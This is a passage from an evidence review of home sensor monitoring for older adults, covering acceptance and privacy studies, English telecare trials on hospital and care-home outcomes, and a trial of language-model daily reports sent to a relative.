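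The nurse and health workers also made the system cost much more than its hardware alone. The researchers had a full-time nurse and paid health workers an extra three dollars an hour for each additional language they spoke. Fritz and colleagues suggest reserving nurses for more serious alerts and leaving minor ones to relatives or brief check-ins. That would save money, but relatives had answered few alerts, and one participant wanted the messages to her support person to stop, saying, "I don't want to alarm her!"

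### Who left before the sensors arrived

Of the 63 people who agreed to take part, 14 withdrew before installation. Seven gave up while signing up for free internet because the provider asked so many personal and financial questions. The researchers then supplied mobile hotspots, which spared later participants the questions.

Others objected to the monitoring itself. People who withdrew mentioned invasion of privacy, too little adaptation to their lives and a lack of communication in their preferred language. Some did not know whether a person or the technology would be responsible for noticing changes in their health. One person said calls from unknown numbers would be too stressful.

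Fritz and colleagues call this kind of stress "digital distress". The term covers both confusion over a form and a sense of being spied on, which need different remedies. A hotspot provides internet access, but someone who does not want a record of her bathing habits will still object to being monitored.

Among those who stayed, privacy worries centred on fraud, identity theft and who owned the data. Several liked the idea of someone watching over them. One participant saw a sensor light up at night and thought, "I'm not alone," but another found the flashing lights bothersome.

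Some participants from immigrant communities asked how the system fitted with the expectation that families look after their parents. The QuietCare social workers had described similar tensions, but here health workers from the same communities were available to discuss them, and the system did not phone participants' children at work.

### Worry and acceptance in the same people

The Oregon Center for Aging and Technology (ORCATECH) installed sensors in older people's homes in Portland, Oregon, to find out whether changes in everyday activity can reveal early cognitive decline. *Intelligent systems for assessing aging changes* (Kaye, Maxwell and colleagues, 2011) describes 265 participants with an average age of 83, who had lived with the sensors for an average of 33 months.

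Motion sensors covered the main rooms, contact sensors detected doors opening, and a row of ceiling sensors measured how fast people walked. Participants could also have a free computer, broadband and lessons. In return, they filled in a weekly health questionnaire and let the researchers monitor their computer use.

By April 2010, 17 people had withdrawn. Nine left immediately, for reasons including unease about the sensors, and eight left later because of poor health or a busy schedule. Of the 24 participants who moved house, 23 chose to have the system reinstalled. The other had moved too far away for the researchers' annual visits. The reinstallations are better evidence of acceptance than a questionnaire, because moving gave participants an easy excuse to stop.

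In *Willingness of older adults to share data and privacy concerns*, Boise, Wild and colleagues (2013) surveyed 119 participants when they joined and again after a year. Over 72 percent accepted the monitoring and were willing to share the data with their doctor or family, but 60 percent had concerns about privacy or security. Those concerns increased over the year, while willingness to share the data remained stable.

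The two percentages add up to 132, so if they describe the same people at the same time, at least 32 percent of participants both accepted the monitoring and worried about it.

That is consistent, since someone can believe a risk is real and still think it worth taking, as many people do when they bank online. Their feelings may also depend on who receives the data. A woman can be happy for her doctor to know how well she sleeps and still worry that a burglar might learn when she is out.

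Boise and colleagues suggest that taking part made people more aware of the risks. The computer monitoring may have contributed. Lyons, Austin and colleagues (2015) report in *Pervasive Computing Technologies to Continuously Assess Alzheimer’s Disease Progression and Intervention Efficacy* that the software recorded typing in groups of three keystrokes, a format meant to hide what the person was writing. A participant who found this out might appreciate the precaution, but she would also learn that software can record what she types.

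People may have stayed despite their greater worry because the monitoring had few consequences for them. The equipment sent its data to the research centre every night. Software flagged dead batteries and drops in activity to the research staff, but the system did not alert families or a telecare centre. Agreeing to share data with a son was therefore largely hypothetical. The survey did not measure how the same people would have felt after a son had phoned several times to ask why they were up at three in the morning.

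The British study *Experiences with home monitoring technology in older adults with traumatic brain injury* (Parkinson, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with six patients and six relatives or friends. The patients had lived for six months with motion and door sensors, smart plugs and a mat under the mattress. One 79-year-old man called the sensors "a big burden" and complained about "all this spying", but he stayed in the study because he thought the system might help other older people and because it reassured his family.

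A questionnaire could correctly count this man as both accepting and worried. Other patients were more relaxed. A woman of 67 said, "Once I knew there were no cameras, I was fine." Another patient had lived with the sensors for six months but declined the interview because he did not want the researchers to record it.

People can also mind being seen without minding the collection of data about them. *I had eyes on me to help me*, a study of people with mild cognitive impairment, separates physical privacy, which concerns who can see one's body and home, from informational privacy. Many participants were at first uneasy about being monitored while undressed, but learning that the device captured only a silhouette helped. Most had no concerns about data collection when asked. The same person could give either answer to a survey that asks only about "privacy", depending on which kind came to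 mind.

### Approval in the Netherlands, and whose it was

The Dutch interviews in *Older people's perspectives regarding the use of sensor monitoring in their home* are the most favourable to monitoring. The researchers spoke to 11 people aged 68 to 93 whose homes had sensors that tracked their daily activity. Health professionals had continuous access to the data so that they could notice a decline early and offer help.

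The interviewees felt safer and saw the sensors as a way to keep living independently. Some said the monitoring helped them stay active. They did not mind the possible loss of privacy because they thought their safety mattered more. Professionals looked at the data, and a resident may find it easier to accept a nurse's interest in her sleep than her daughter's.

But if one user in ten resented the sensors, a random sample of only 11 would miss all of them almost one time in three. The interviewees had also agreed to the sensors and still had them, so the sample left out anyone who had refused them. Residents who can't see what the sensors record have to trust the professionals' account of it, and the researchers recommended looking for new ways to give older people access to their own data.

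In 2018 and 2019, the city of Breda wrote to all older people living alone and offered them free sensors. Infrared motion sensors in the most used parts of the home learned a resident's routine over two weeks. After that, relatives could follow the resident's activities on a phone or tablet and received an alert if something was unusual.

Braspenning, Cranen and colleagues (2022), in *A Multiple Stakeholder Perspective on the Drivers and Barriers*, interviewed five relatives, five care professionals and four managers about the programme. They interviewed no residents and acknowledge that they do not know what residents wanted. All three groups thought the system could monitor someone without intruding on their privacy, but none of them had to live with it. Braspenning and colleagues call the relatives, who received the alerts, the system's primary users.

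Professionals feared that the alerts would burden relatives. The relatives disagreed, saying they had only needed to get used to them, but they did complain about reliability. One said "we never know where she sleeps", because the system reported that the woman was asleep when she was not in bed. The relative had good reason to want to know, since someone inactive outside her bed may have fallen. But the remark also suggests that relatives can quickly come to expect to know everything another adult does at night.

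Professionals were not always keen to promote the sensors either. A manager recalled staff objecting that "we are not commercial sellers" and asking who would make money from their clients. Staff also had little freedom to act on what the sensors recorded. The home care service could not visit later when a client had slept badly, because its schedule was fixed, so she would give up some privacy over her sleep and still be woken at the usual time.

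Some respondents thought that lonely or depressed clients needed people rather than sensors. The QuietCare tenants who wanted an aide would probably have agreed. Braspenning and colleagues concluded that removing the cost was not enough to make the programme succeed.

For another Dutch study, *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle*, researchers interviewed 22 relatives, professional carers and managers in two care organisations, but again no residents.

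### Volunteers and customers

None of the teams behind the systems below describes monitoring residents by camera or using an alarm centre that could send an ambulance. Their studies differ in who took part and who received the data.

| System | Who took part | Who received the data | What could follow an unusual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost smart home, north-western United States | People in poverty, recruited mainly at meetings in subsidised housing | Resident, a chosen relative or friend, health workers, nurses | Emails, texts and a phone call in office hours |
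| ORCATECH, Oregon | Healthy, mostly well-educated people in their seventies, eighties and nineties | Researchers | A check by research staff |
| Dutch interviews | 11 people who had sensors at home | Health professionals | An offer of preventive care |
| Breda | Older people living alone who accepted a free offer | Relatives | Whatever the relative decided to do |
| British brain injury study | Patients who had recently left hospital | Researchers, and relatives through an app | No response from the researchers, who did not watch live |

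One objection to the favourable figures is that people who volunteer for research differ from people whom a landlord or a daughter approaches with a product. In the low-cost smart home study, more than 80 people came to hear about the system and 49 had it installed, so at most about 60 percent of those interested enough to attend ended up with sensors. Fritz and colleagues do not report how many tenants stayed away. If, for illustration, 800 people had known about the meetings, only six percent of them would have taken the system, and the researchers could still report that nearly everyone who had it was content.

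Volunteers in Oregon were even less typical. The researchers recruited them at talks and from lists of people who already took part in research. The volunteers averaged 15.5 years of education, and most had no cognitive impairment when they joined. Kaye and colleagues say that their results represent active, healthy older people who are willing to have such systems, and that the free computer and broadband probably helped to recruit and keep participants.

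A later American study selected its participants in a similar way. *Use of in-home activity monitoring technologies in older adult veterans* (Leese, Dorociak and colleagues, 2021) followed 30 veterans, all white and 28 of them men. To join, they had to own a computer, use it at least weekly and have broadband. When the equipment failed, staff helped by phone and then visited if necessary, and participants with mild cognitive impairment needed more of these visits. Without such visits, customers with the same impairment might give up on a device when it fails.

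Need also affects who volunteers. The review *Understanding how, for whom and under what circumstances telecare can support independence* found that older adults who saw a high risk of losing their independence were more willing to accept passive sensors. Monitoring was more likely to affect the autonomy and sense of identity of people who did not see that risk. The volunteers' approval is therefore a reasonable guide to how people who want sensors will get on with them, but a poor guide to how many people in a building will want them.

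But selection does not explain the whole difference. Everyone who has a system has agreed to it, so comparing how many people later give it up avoids part of the problem. QuietCare lost eight of its 31 users in a year, while ORCATECH lost about 2.6 percent of its participants a year and the low-cost smart home lost one of 49 in six months. QuietCare's users were also self-selected, if anything more strictly, since nearly everyone else had refused.

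The comparison is still imperfect. Some QuietCare users had accepted the system to please a social worker, while research participants may have stayed to help science or, in the low-cost smart home study, to get a $50 gift card at the end. Research participants also knew that their study would end, though this matters less in Oregon, where people kept the sensors for years. The difference may plausibly also be due to what an alert could lead to, but no researcher in these studies offered the same sensors to similar people with and without a call centre.

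Offering monitoring to everyone would at least give a more realistic acceptance rate. Breda wrote to all its older residents living alone to offer it, but Braspenning and colleagues do not report how many accepted.

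## Telecare trials in England and whether monitoring makes people safer

Trading some privacy for safety, as the Dutch interviewees did, is reasonable if monitoring makes people safer. Two large randomised trials in England tested whether it does, using equipment that councils were already installing, and neither found a clear benefit.

### A year of telecare in Cornwall, Kent and Newham

In 2006 the Department of Health set up the Whole System Demonstrator, a group of pilot projects to test whether technology could reduce the need for hospital and social care. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) reports the telecare results for 2,600 people from 217 general practices. The researchers randomly assigned each practice's participants, as a group, to either telecare or their usual care for a year.

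People could join if, for example, they already had home care, had a history of falls, or had a carer who was struggling. Participants' average age was 75, though a fifth were under 65. The telecare group got a pendant, a base unit that passed alerts to a monitoring centre, and an average of 4.2 other devices. About 89 percent had environmental sensors, such as smoke or gas detectors, but only 23 percent had a fall detector. Usual care could also include a pendant and a smoke detector.

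Over the year, 46.8 percent of the telecare group and 49.2 percent of the control group went into hospital at least once, a relative reduction of 4.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval from a 12.9 percent reduction to a 3.2 percent increase). The difference became statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for age, previous use of care and other characteristics, but not when they adjusted instead for each person's predicted risk of an emergency admission. They therefore did not treat it as convincing.

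The trial recruited fewer people than planned, but Steventon and colleagues argue that this does not explain the result. They designed the trial to detect a reduction of 17.5 percent, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval falls short of that. A smaller but worthwhile benefit is still possible, since a reduction of 12.9 percent would keep about six more people in every hundred out of hospital each year.

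### Whether telecare keeps people with dementia at home

The Whole System Demonstrator did not specifically recruit people with dementia, whom telecare providers often describe as having the most to gain. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021) reports the ATTILA trial, which enrolled 495 people with dementia or similar difficulties between 2013 and 2016. Their average age was 81, and about half lived with a carer.

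Local staff were supposed to assess each person's needs. They could then give the 248 people in one group any device they thought suitable, such as a medication reminder, a fall detector or a location tracker. The 247 people in the other group could have only a pendant, a key safe, and smoke and carbon monoxide detectors that were not linked to a call centre.

The main outcome was how long people stayed out of a care home. During the trial, 93 people with the full package and 107 with the basic one moved into care. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' rates of moving into care, was 0.76 (confidence interval 0.58 to 1.01). But the full-package group happened to be less impaired in everyday activities at the start. Adjusting for this difference raised the ratio to 0.84 (0.63 to 1.12).

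The trial's full report, *Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home* (Gathercole, Bradley and colleagues, 2021), gives another reason for caution. Its participant flow data show that 75 people in each group had moved into care after two years, so the difference of 14 arose entirely in the later follow-up.

| Outcome | More equipment | Comparison group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
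|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole System Demonstrator, 12 months** | | | |
| Went into hospital | 46.8% | 49.2% | 4.8% lower (12.9% lower to 3.2% higher) |
| Hospital admissions for falls, per person | 0.14 | 0.11 | 22% higher (12% lower to 56% higher) |
| Moved permanently into care | 3.1% | 3.2% | 1.5% lower (45% lower to 43% higher) |
| Died | 8.7% | 8.9% | 2.7% lower (28% lower to 23% higher) |
| **ATTILA, whole follow-up** | | | |
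| Moved permanently into care | 93 of 248 | 107 of 247 | Rate 16% lower, adjusted (37% lower to 12% higher) |
| Died while still living at home | 41 of 248 | 48 of 247 | Rate 27% lower (52% lower to 11% higher) |

Most of these intervals are wide enough to include both a useful benefit and some harm. In the Whole System Demonstrator, the telecare group had more admissions for falls, but it had also had more in the three months before the trial, so the difference is not good evidence of harm.

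ATTILA recorded 182 serious falls among people with the full package and 187 among those with the basic one. A fall counted as serious if, for example, the person needed hospital treatment or the emergency services. This definition can make the equipment look less effective than it is. If a detector brings an ambulance to a woman who would otherwise have waited on the floor for her daughter, her fall is counted as serious because the ambulance came.

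The reasons people moved into care are harder to interpret. Twelve people with the full package moved because of safety concerns, compared with four in the other group. Howard and colleagues suggest that the equipment may have made families more aware of risks. If so, residents have reason to worry that monitoring will lead to talk of moving out.

However, the researchers counted a move as a "safety" move if anyone had mentioned safety, even alongside other reasons. The full-package group had fewer moves because of wandering (5 against 13) or because the person could no longer manage everyday activities (14 against 29). Some families with sensors may have mentioned safety when describing a move that would have happened anyway. The numbers are also small, and fewer people with the full package moved overall.

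People with the full package rated their own quality of life lower than those in the basic group did. Over two years, the difference was 0.105 quality-adjusted life years, or about 38 days in full health (interval about 3 to 74 days). Carers' ratings of the same people showed no difference. Researchers who spent time in some of the homes found that the technology could disrupt daily life, which might explain the lower ratings. But many people's own ratings were missing by the end, more of them in the basic group, and Howard and colleagues advise caution about this result.

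### What the installers put into people's homes

The full package often differed from what the assessor had recommended. Gathercole and colleagues found that 53 percent of recommended devices had not been installed after 24 weeks, and that 62 percent of installed devices had not been recommended.

Part of this mismatch is harmless, because installers often added a key safe or a smoke detector that nobody had listed. But even excluding the types of device that the basic group could also have, 180 of the remaining 411 devices (44 percent) had not been recommended. Installers fitted only 31 of the 75 fall detectors that assessors had recommended, and they fitted another 22 for people whose assessment had not recommended one.

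That makes 53 fall detectors for 248 people, so at most 21 percent of the group had one. The share in the Whole System Demonstrator was almost the same. Both trials therefore tested what councils provided as telecare, not what happens when everyone at risk has a working fall detector. In ATTILA, about two-fifths of the devices in the full-package group were basic types that the comparison group could also have.

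Howard and colleagues consider the poor match a major limitation, but point out that it reflects ordinary practice in England. The trial is therefore quite useful to a council deciding whether to expand its existing service, but much less useful to a daughter choosing one well-fitted detector for a mother who falls every month. The equipment is also old now, and neither trial tested an AI caretaker that could ask a resident what had happened.

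People in the comparison groups could have pendants, so the trials don't show whether a pendant is better than nothing. If pendants already prevent much of the harm, extra sensors have less to add. But people in the Cambridge study rarely pressed their alarms after a fall, which gives some reason to doubt that pendants prevent that much.

### Fewer falls in a building with QuietCare

Patel and Gunnarsson report a much more favourable result from two American assisted living facilities, where residents have their own rooms and staff help with daily tasks. The facilities belonged to the same company and had about 40 residents each, with an average age of 88. Over 12 months, staff recorded 25 falls in the facility with QuietCare and 69 in the one without.

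The study did not assign the facilities at random, and it does not establish whether the QuietCare building already had fewer falls before the sensors. The researchers discarded the baseline data because they were unsure how many weeks it covered. Their statistical model estimated a constant gap in falls between the two buildings, after allowing for a decline at both. Better staffing, different residents or different flooring could just as well explain such a gap.

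The p-value of 0.0001 shows that the weekly counts probably differed by more than chance, but it does not solve this problem, because there were still only two buildings. Staff also entered the falls by hand. Staff in the Japanese facility missed most falls, so a difference in record-keeping alone could produce a large gap.

The difference in hospital stays was much smaller, with 48 in the QuietCare facility and 57 in the other, and could be due to chance. Patel's employer sold the system, and the paper also presents it as good for a facility's revenue. The paper cites earlier work in which QuietCare revealed a need for more care and raised the average monthly charge by $107 per resident. Some residents may have needed that care, but they or their families would have had to pay for it.

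Evidence from other institutions is less encouraging. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* reviews 20 studies of detection systems in hospitals and care homes and finds no consistent reduction in falls or injuries. One trial estimated that injurious falls were 44 percent less common with the system, but the confidence interval ranged from 83 percent fewer to 79 percent more. Another estimated that they were 60 percent more common, with a confidence interval from 17 percent fewer to about three times as many. Four of the five randomised trials had a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

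Some newer results are positive, including those for the English camera lamps and the American smartwatch programme, but neither of these evaluations assigned people or homes at random. *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* (Rama, Zuberi and colleagues, 2025) also describes a study by Finch and colleagues in which older people with home monitoring had fewer emergency visits and hospital admissions.

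A broader meta-analysis, *Clinical outcomes of digital sensor alerting systems in remote monitoring*, found 9.6 percent fewer hospital admissions across six pooled studies (interval 4.9 to 14.3 percent). The studies' results varied greatly, and two other ways of pooling the evidence showed no significant change. The analysis also includes systems that track the symptoms of lung disease or cancer. A nurse who sees a patient's breathing get worse may be able to adjust the treatment and prevent an admission, but a fall detector sends its alert only after the person has fallen.

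### How a trial can miss the people an alarm rescued

Gathercole and colleagues write that the technology in ATTILA "sometimes averted crises". This is compatible with the lack of a clear average effect, because a few rescues may not noticeably change the average across hundreds of people whose outcomes depended on other things.

The figures from the Whole System Demonstrator show how easily this can happen. About 270 of the 1,190 people analysed in the telecare group had a fall detector. At the control group's rate of 0.11 admissions for falls per person per year, they would have had about 30 such admissions a year. Suppose the detectors prevented ten of these, which would be a large effect for a device that responds only after someone has fallen.

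Ten fewer admissions would have reduced the whole group's admissions for falls by about eight percent and all its hospital admissions by less than one percent. The trial could not have distinguished either change from chance. Installers probably gave detectors to people who fell more than average, but even if those people had twice as many admissions and the detectors prevented 20, total hospital admissions would have dropped by less than two percent.

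Moves into care were even rarer, with about three percent of each group, or fewer than 40 people, moving during the year. Steventon and colleagues suggest that the trial may have enrolled people at low risk of needing a care home, or that a benefit might take longer to appear.

Alarms can also do little to prevent admissions to hospital or a care home. A woman with a broken hip needs hospital treatment however quickly help arrives. In ATTILA, the most common reason for moving into care was that the person could no longer manage everyday activities, such as dressing, which a sensor cannot do for them. Falls accounted for only 26 of the 200 moves, 13 in each group. An alarm may even increase admissions if it brings an ambulance to someone who would have got up alone.

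Non-use reduces the measured effect further. Both trials analysed people in the group they were assigned to, regardless of what equipment they received or used. This keeps the comparison fair, but the average includes people who did not wear their pendants. It also includes 117 people in the Whole System Demonstrator's telecare group who got only a base unit with a pendant or smoke detector.

Telecare also depends on someone responding to the alert. In ATTILA, 27 percent of the monitored devices relied entirely on relatives or other unpaid helpers to respond. If a son does not respond to an alert about his father, that would count in the trial as a failure of telecare, even if the detector worked perfectly. This is fair from the father's point of view, but an engineer couldn't tell from the result whether to improve the detector or find a second person to call.

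### Faster help, fewer falls and peace of mind

The most direct benefit of a fall detector is faster help, but neither English trial used time on the floor as an outcome. The best evidence for faster help in the studies described so far comes from the English camera lamps, but the staff who responded to them were already in the building. A relative half an hour away will take much longer to arrive, even if the alert is immediate.

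A trial that measured long lies might not need to be very large. In Cambridge, 20 of the 110 people over 90 had at least one long lie in a year. If a detector halved that share, a trial with about 220 people of that age in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial would be slightly smaller than ATTILA. A trial with younger people would need more participants because fewer of them would have a long lie.

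Preventing a fall requires action beforehand, such as the camera lamps lighting up when someone gets out of bed. QuietCare might also have prevented some falls, for example if extra trips to the bathroom led staff to discover an infection, but Patel and Gunnarsson did not trace any prevented fall to an alert. A resident who accepts a detector because she is afraid of falling may therefore expect a benefit it does not provide.

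Relatives' peace of mind is a separate benefit, and ATTILA is one of the few randomised trials to measure something close to it. Carers completed questionnaires about the burden of caring, anxiety and depression, and their scores did not differ between the groups over 24 weeks. The researchers based the size of the trial on moves into care, so they set no target number of carers, according to *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being*.

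Nearly half of ATTILA's participants lived with a carer, who could hear a fall from the next room and may have gained little from a remote alert. Rama and colleagues report that some carers who lived apart from the person found monitoring helpful and worried less. Their relief is a benefit, but it does not show that the resident is safer. A daughter may worry less even if the detector misses half her mother's falls, because she does not hear about those falls.

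## Daily reports written by a language model for a son

A daily report comes too late to bring help after a fall. It is meant to give relatives peace of mind, which the carers in the ATTILA trial did not clearly gain from telecare. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried such reports in one family for three months. A language model wrote a daily summary for a son who lived apart from his 81-year-old mother, using readings from her watch and from 33 sensors in her home. She could read each summary before he did.

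The researchers first interviewed two older adults and 12 relatives of older adults. An earlier version of the paper, from June 2026, describes the answers of 11 relatives in detail.

### What relatives wanted to know

The 11 relatives were aged 22 to 65, and most were children or grandchildren of the person they helped. They read sample reports about an older adult they did not know. The reports were based on data from a phone, a watch and conversations with a chat program.

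They wanted more detail than the researchers had expected. One asked for "as much as possible", and another wanted to know exactly when her relative went to church and came home. All of them preferred daily reports to weekly ones. A woman who called her mother every day said she would "freak out" if nobody answered, but would panic less if she knew her mother had friends over for a barbecue.

One 65-year-old woman caring for a parent wanted detailed reports about that parent, but she thought as much detail about herself might overwhelm her daughter.

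Some family members had reason not to rely on what their older relatives told them. One said that her relative hid problems to avoid worrying anyone, and once didn't tell the family that she had passed out from not eating. A report might have revealed this, whether or not she wanted her family to know.

Most relatives thought the older person would be willing to share such reports. "I don't think there's anything in here that would violate her privacy," one daughter said. This is weak evidence of what her mother would say, so Berridge and Wetle compared older women's views with those of their own adult children in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*.

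The researchers interviewed 12 relatives but only two older adults, so they mostly learned what readers of the reports wanted. One result was a section on whether the resident had worn and charged her devices. Relatives wanted it so that they could remind her, and it also explains gaps in the data. But if a resident took off her watch to have an afternoon to herself, her son would see in the report that she hadn't worn it.

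### From sensor readings to a page of text

The sample reports came from an earlier system, Vital Insight, which summarised each hour and then combined the hourly summaries into a daily one. It had scored 91.5 percent for factual accuracy in a previous test, and the researchers found no plainly false statements in the four days of samples. But they found that one report described "minimal movement" on a day when the person had taken 1,155 steps.

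An hourly summary might describe ten steps as "very low movement". When the model later summarised the whole day, it had these descriptions but not the step counts, so it could not add up the steps. The phone's location data also showed that the person had travelled less than 30 metres, which may have made the day look even quieter.

After the interviews, the researchers redesigned the process to keep the numbers:

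1. Simple rules calculate figures such as total steps, distance travelled and the range of the heart rate, and put them into fixed templates. The language model plays no part in this.
2. Software turns the other readings into short descriptions in words and arranges them in order of time.
3. The model writes a factual paragraph on each topic, such as activity or health, using only the most relevant data.
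4. For the more complicated topics, it looks for an explanation in other data. If the watch recorded many steps and a fast heartbeat but the phone hardly moved, a conversation with the chat program might reveal an exercise class on Zoom.
5. A final step combines the paragraphs, removes repetition, makes the wording warmer and adds a one-line overview of the day.

The model also names the source of each statement in brackets, so a reader can tell what came from the watch and what from a conversation.

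The fourth step makes the report more useful but riskier. A step count is enough to support "She took 3,000 steps before noon", but "She took an exercise class" is an interpretation, and a relative may remember it long after forgetting the bracket that followed it.

To produce the paragraphs, the system sends its descriptions of the readings, in chronological order, to a model run by OpenAI, so the company receives a fairly detailed account of the resident's day. GLOSS, a separate system from the same research group, keeps raw data on the computer that runs it. It uses several copies of a language model, each with its own task, to answer questions about phone and watch data (Choube, Le and colleagues, 2025). The model writes a short program, the local computer runs it on the raw readings, and the model receives the result, such as a total or an average. If the result does not answer the question,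 the model writes another program, for up to five rounds.

This arrangement keeps most of the minute-by-minute record from the company that provides the model. The totals sent to the model can still be intimate, such as the number of trips to the bathroom at night.

Choube and colleagues tested GLOSS with questions from seven researchers, such as whether someone had exercised outdoors that week. GLOSS correctly answered 87.9 percent of a sample of these questions, compared with 29.3 percent for a common method in which the model looks up written descriptions of the data without running code. When they asked the same question three times, GLOSS gave the same answer every time in only 66.2 percent of cases.

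An answer counted as correct if it followed from the data by the logic the system had chosen. This is a sensible way to mark open questions, but it doesn't test whether that logic was a good choice. If a system defines an active day by distance travelled, it can report that a woman who spent the day gardening was inactive and be marked correct.

### What made a report satisfying

Eleven relatives compared the redesigned reports with the old ones, again for an older adult they did not know. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction rose from 3.64 to 4.23 and trust from 3.95 to 4.45. The relatives could not check any of the statements, so the trust ratings measure how trustworthy the reports seemed.

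The redesign helped most on days with missing data. Satisfaction with those reports rose from 3.41 to 4.32, slightly above the 4.14 for redesigned reports on days with complete data. Reading order may explain that last difference, since people always read the reports for incomplete days first. Even so, relatives' satisfaction is not a reliable way to judge a report, because a well-organised page can satisfy a reader even when the system has missed part of the day.

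The tone of the reports can also be a problem. Ten of the 11 relatives preferred "your loved one" to "the user", and several found the warmer wording comforting. The eleventh thought the warm version was "too good and like a story" given how little evidence there was. Another relative wanted to know where the sentence about "good self-care and positive experiences" had come from. It came from the chat program, but this was not clear from the report.

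Many relatives looked for raw figures they could judge for themselves. One read that the older person had taken 10,233 steps indoors during a barbecue and said, "That seems like a lot of steps inside a house." Another, reading about a lost Wi-Fi connection, asked whether it was "Grandma's fault or the device's fault". These are good questions, but a report with enough evidence for a son to check every conclusion would also reveal much of the record that a summary could leave out.

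### An hour to read the report first

In the three-month trial, the woman had about an hour to read each report before it went to her son. She could remove individual sentences or stop the whole report. If she did nothing, the system sent it.

The system produced a report on 90 of the 93 days. The mother opened 95.6 percent of the reports and her son opened 90.0 percent. She removed ten sentences in total, on three days.

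Unlike QuietCare's residents, the woman in the trial could preview exactly what her son was about to learn. The preview was written in ordinary sentences, which are easier to judge than a general consent form about "activity data".

The small number of removals has several possible explanations, and the count alone is not enough to tell which apply. She may have been content with nearly everything in the reports, or thought that removing a sentence was not worth the trouble. Some people might also worry that a missing or oddly short report would alarm their family more than the sentence they took out.

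The preview gives her limited control because reports are sent by default. In the fifth period of the trial, the emails went to her spam folder and her logins fell to 79.2 percent. Any report she missed would have gone to her son unchecked, with her silence counted as agreement. Even a report she opened in the evening may have reached him hours earlier.

Sending nothing until the resident approved it would have prevented this. But that default could have failed her son instead, because a spam filter could have left him without reports for days, and he might have assumed that something had happened to her.

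To use the preview fully, a resident also has to read a page about herself every day, within an hour, and decide how each sentence will sound to someone else. This woman, who was healthy and independent, did so on most days. A resident with memory problems might forget about the reports, and because they are sent by default, she would then share everything.

Her son's use declined to 78.3 percent in the last period. He may have been busy, or the reports may have become less interesting once he had read dozens about a healthy woman's ordinary days. Three months is too short to tell whether he would have kept reading.

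### Accurate sentences that gave a false impression

The report for 3 June described the woman as mostly sedentary. She went for walks, but the sensors were in her home and recorded much less of the walks than of her time indoors. Even if every reading was correct and the description summarized them fairly, it would give her son the wrong idea of how active she was.

A better language model would not necessarily have prevented this. It can only summarise what was recorded, unless someone tells it what the sensors are likely to miss. Adding more indoor sensors could make the problem worse, because they would add detail about her sitting at home but none about her walks.

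The phrase "mostly sedentary" would be misleading even with perfect sensors. It is accurate by hours for someone who is awake for 15 hours and walks for two of them, but to a doctor or a worried son it suggests a person who hardly exercises.

The system also made plain mistakes, such as inventing a nap. A resident can easily spot that error, because she knows whether she slept. The description "mostly sedentary" is harder to object to, because she did spend most of the day indoors. If she complains, she may seem to be disputing the facts when she is objecting to what the report leaves out.

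Removing the sentence would have kept her son from getting the false impression, but he would not have learned about the walk unless she told him. She might then end up defending her exercise habits on the phone, a mild form of the accounting for one's habits that Berridge described among monitored residents.

At first, the woman was willing to share everything with her son. Her view changed over the course of the check-ins with the researchers, as she and her son lived with the reports. Li and colleagues describe tensions that developed over agency, reassurance, privacy, trust and communication, which they attribute partly to the limits of the sensors and partly to existing misunderstandings between mother and son.

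She was healthy and got on well with her son, so she may have had nothing to hide from him when she first agreed to the reports. But she could only picture her day as she knew it, and could not yet know what the sensors would miss or how the model would word its reports. A person can be happy for her son to know everything she does and still mind a stranger's description of it, especially one that makes her sound frailer than she is.

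This also limits what a consent form can achieve. At the start, the woman was as willing to share her data with family as most people in the Oregon survey, but she could not know what she was agreeing to until she saw the reports.

A report can also make the resident's day sound better than it was. If the system describes a normal day because she moved around the kitchen as usual, her son may not call, even though she was in pain or had eaten nothing. Several of the relatives interviewed said they would use reports to decide when to call and what to ask about, and did not intend to stop calling. In a family that calls less often, a mistaken report that all is well could go unnoticed for longer.

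These problems would probably be worse in ordinary use than they were in the trial. The researchers reviewed most of the reports and kept adjusting the system based on feedback from the mother and son. A company with thousands of customers could not give each family that much attention. The mother and son also had little conflict, so they could clear up a misleading sentence by talking about it. In a family already arguing about a care home, a son could quote "mostly sedentary" as evidence.

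The trial involved only one mother and one son, so it cannot show how often such sentences occur or how most families would react to them. It does show that they can occur even with a willing resident, an interested son and researchers checking the text, which are close to ideal conditions.

### Floor plans, abstract art and generated sketches

A picture can also leave out detail, telling a son that his mother has been up and about without telling him what she did. About twenty years ago, researchers put a picture frame in a son's home that displayed data on the activity of his mother, who lived alone 50 miles away. Sensors in her home supplied the data, whereas in an earlier test people had stood in for the sensors. *Digital Family Portraits* reports that the family found the frame acceptable after a year.

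Generative AI can now draw such pictures. In the design for one ten-day study, older adults and their adult children receive prompts on their phones, report what they are doing and look at ready-made AI sketches of everyday activities. The parents say whether they would share such a sketch, and the children say whether they would want to receive it. In interviews afterwards, both explain what they would not want to share or receive. The study is meant to measure how far the two generations differ, but it does not yet show what either prefers. Because the sketches are ready-made, a parent will be judging a picture of a typical activity rather than a drawing of her own bad morning.

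In *Privacy vs. Awareness*, Li, Zong and colleagues (2023) showed five older adults and five of their adult relatives the same activities in three forms: ordinary video, a floor plan with a star marking the person's position and grey dots showing where she had been, and abstract art in which her movements produced geometric patterns. A researcher acted out the activities in a mock apartment, so nobody had to share their own data.

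| Display | Usefulness to relatives | Older adults' comfort, all activities | Comfort when the person uses the toilet | Comfort when the person falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 1.95 | 1.31 | 0 | 2 |
| Floor plan | 1.6 | 1.69 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Abstract art | 0.35 | 1.3 | 1.33 | 1 |

All scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 2. Each group had five people, so small differences mean little, but some of the differences are large.

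The relatives found the art nearly useless. They could recognise sleep, because a motionless person produces a single pattern, but none could identify a fall, a meal or a visit to the toilet. With the floor plan, four of the five recognised the fall.

The researchers had expected the older adults to find the art the most private option. At the end, the participants rated it as protecting their privacy as well as the floor plan did. But immediately after seeing each picture, they were no more comfortable sharing the art than the video. They could not interpret the art, and some suspected that their children could. "I don't understand it at all. Do my kids understand this?" one asked.

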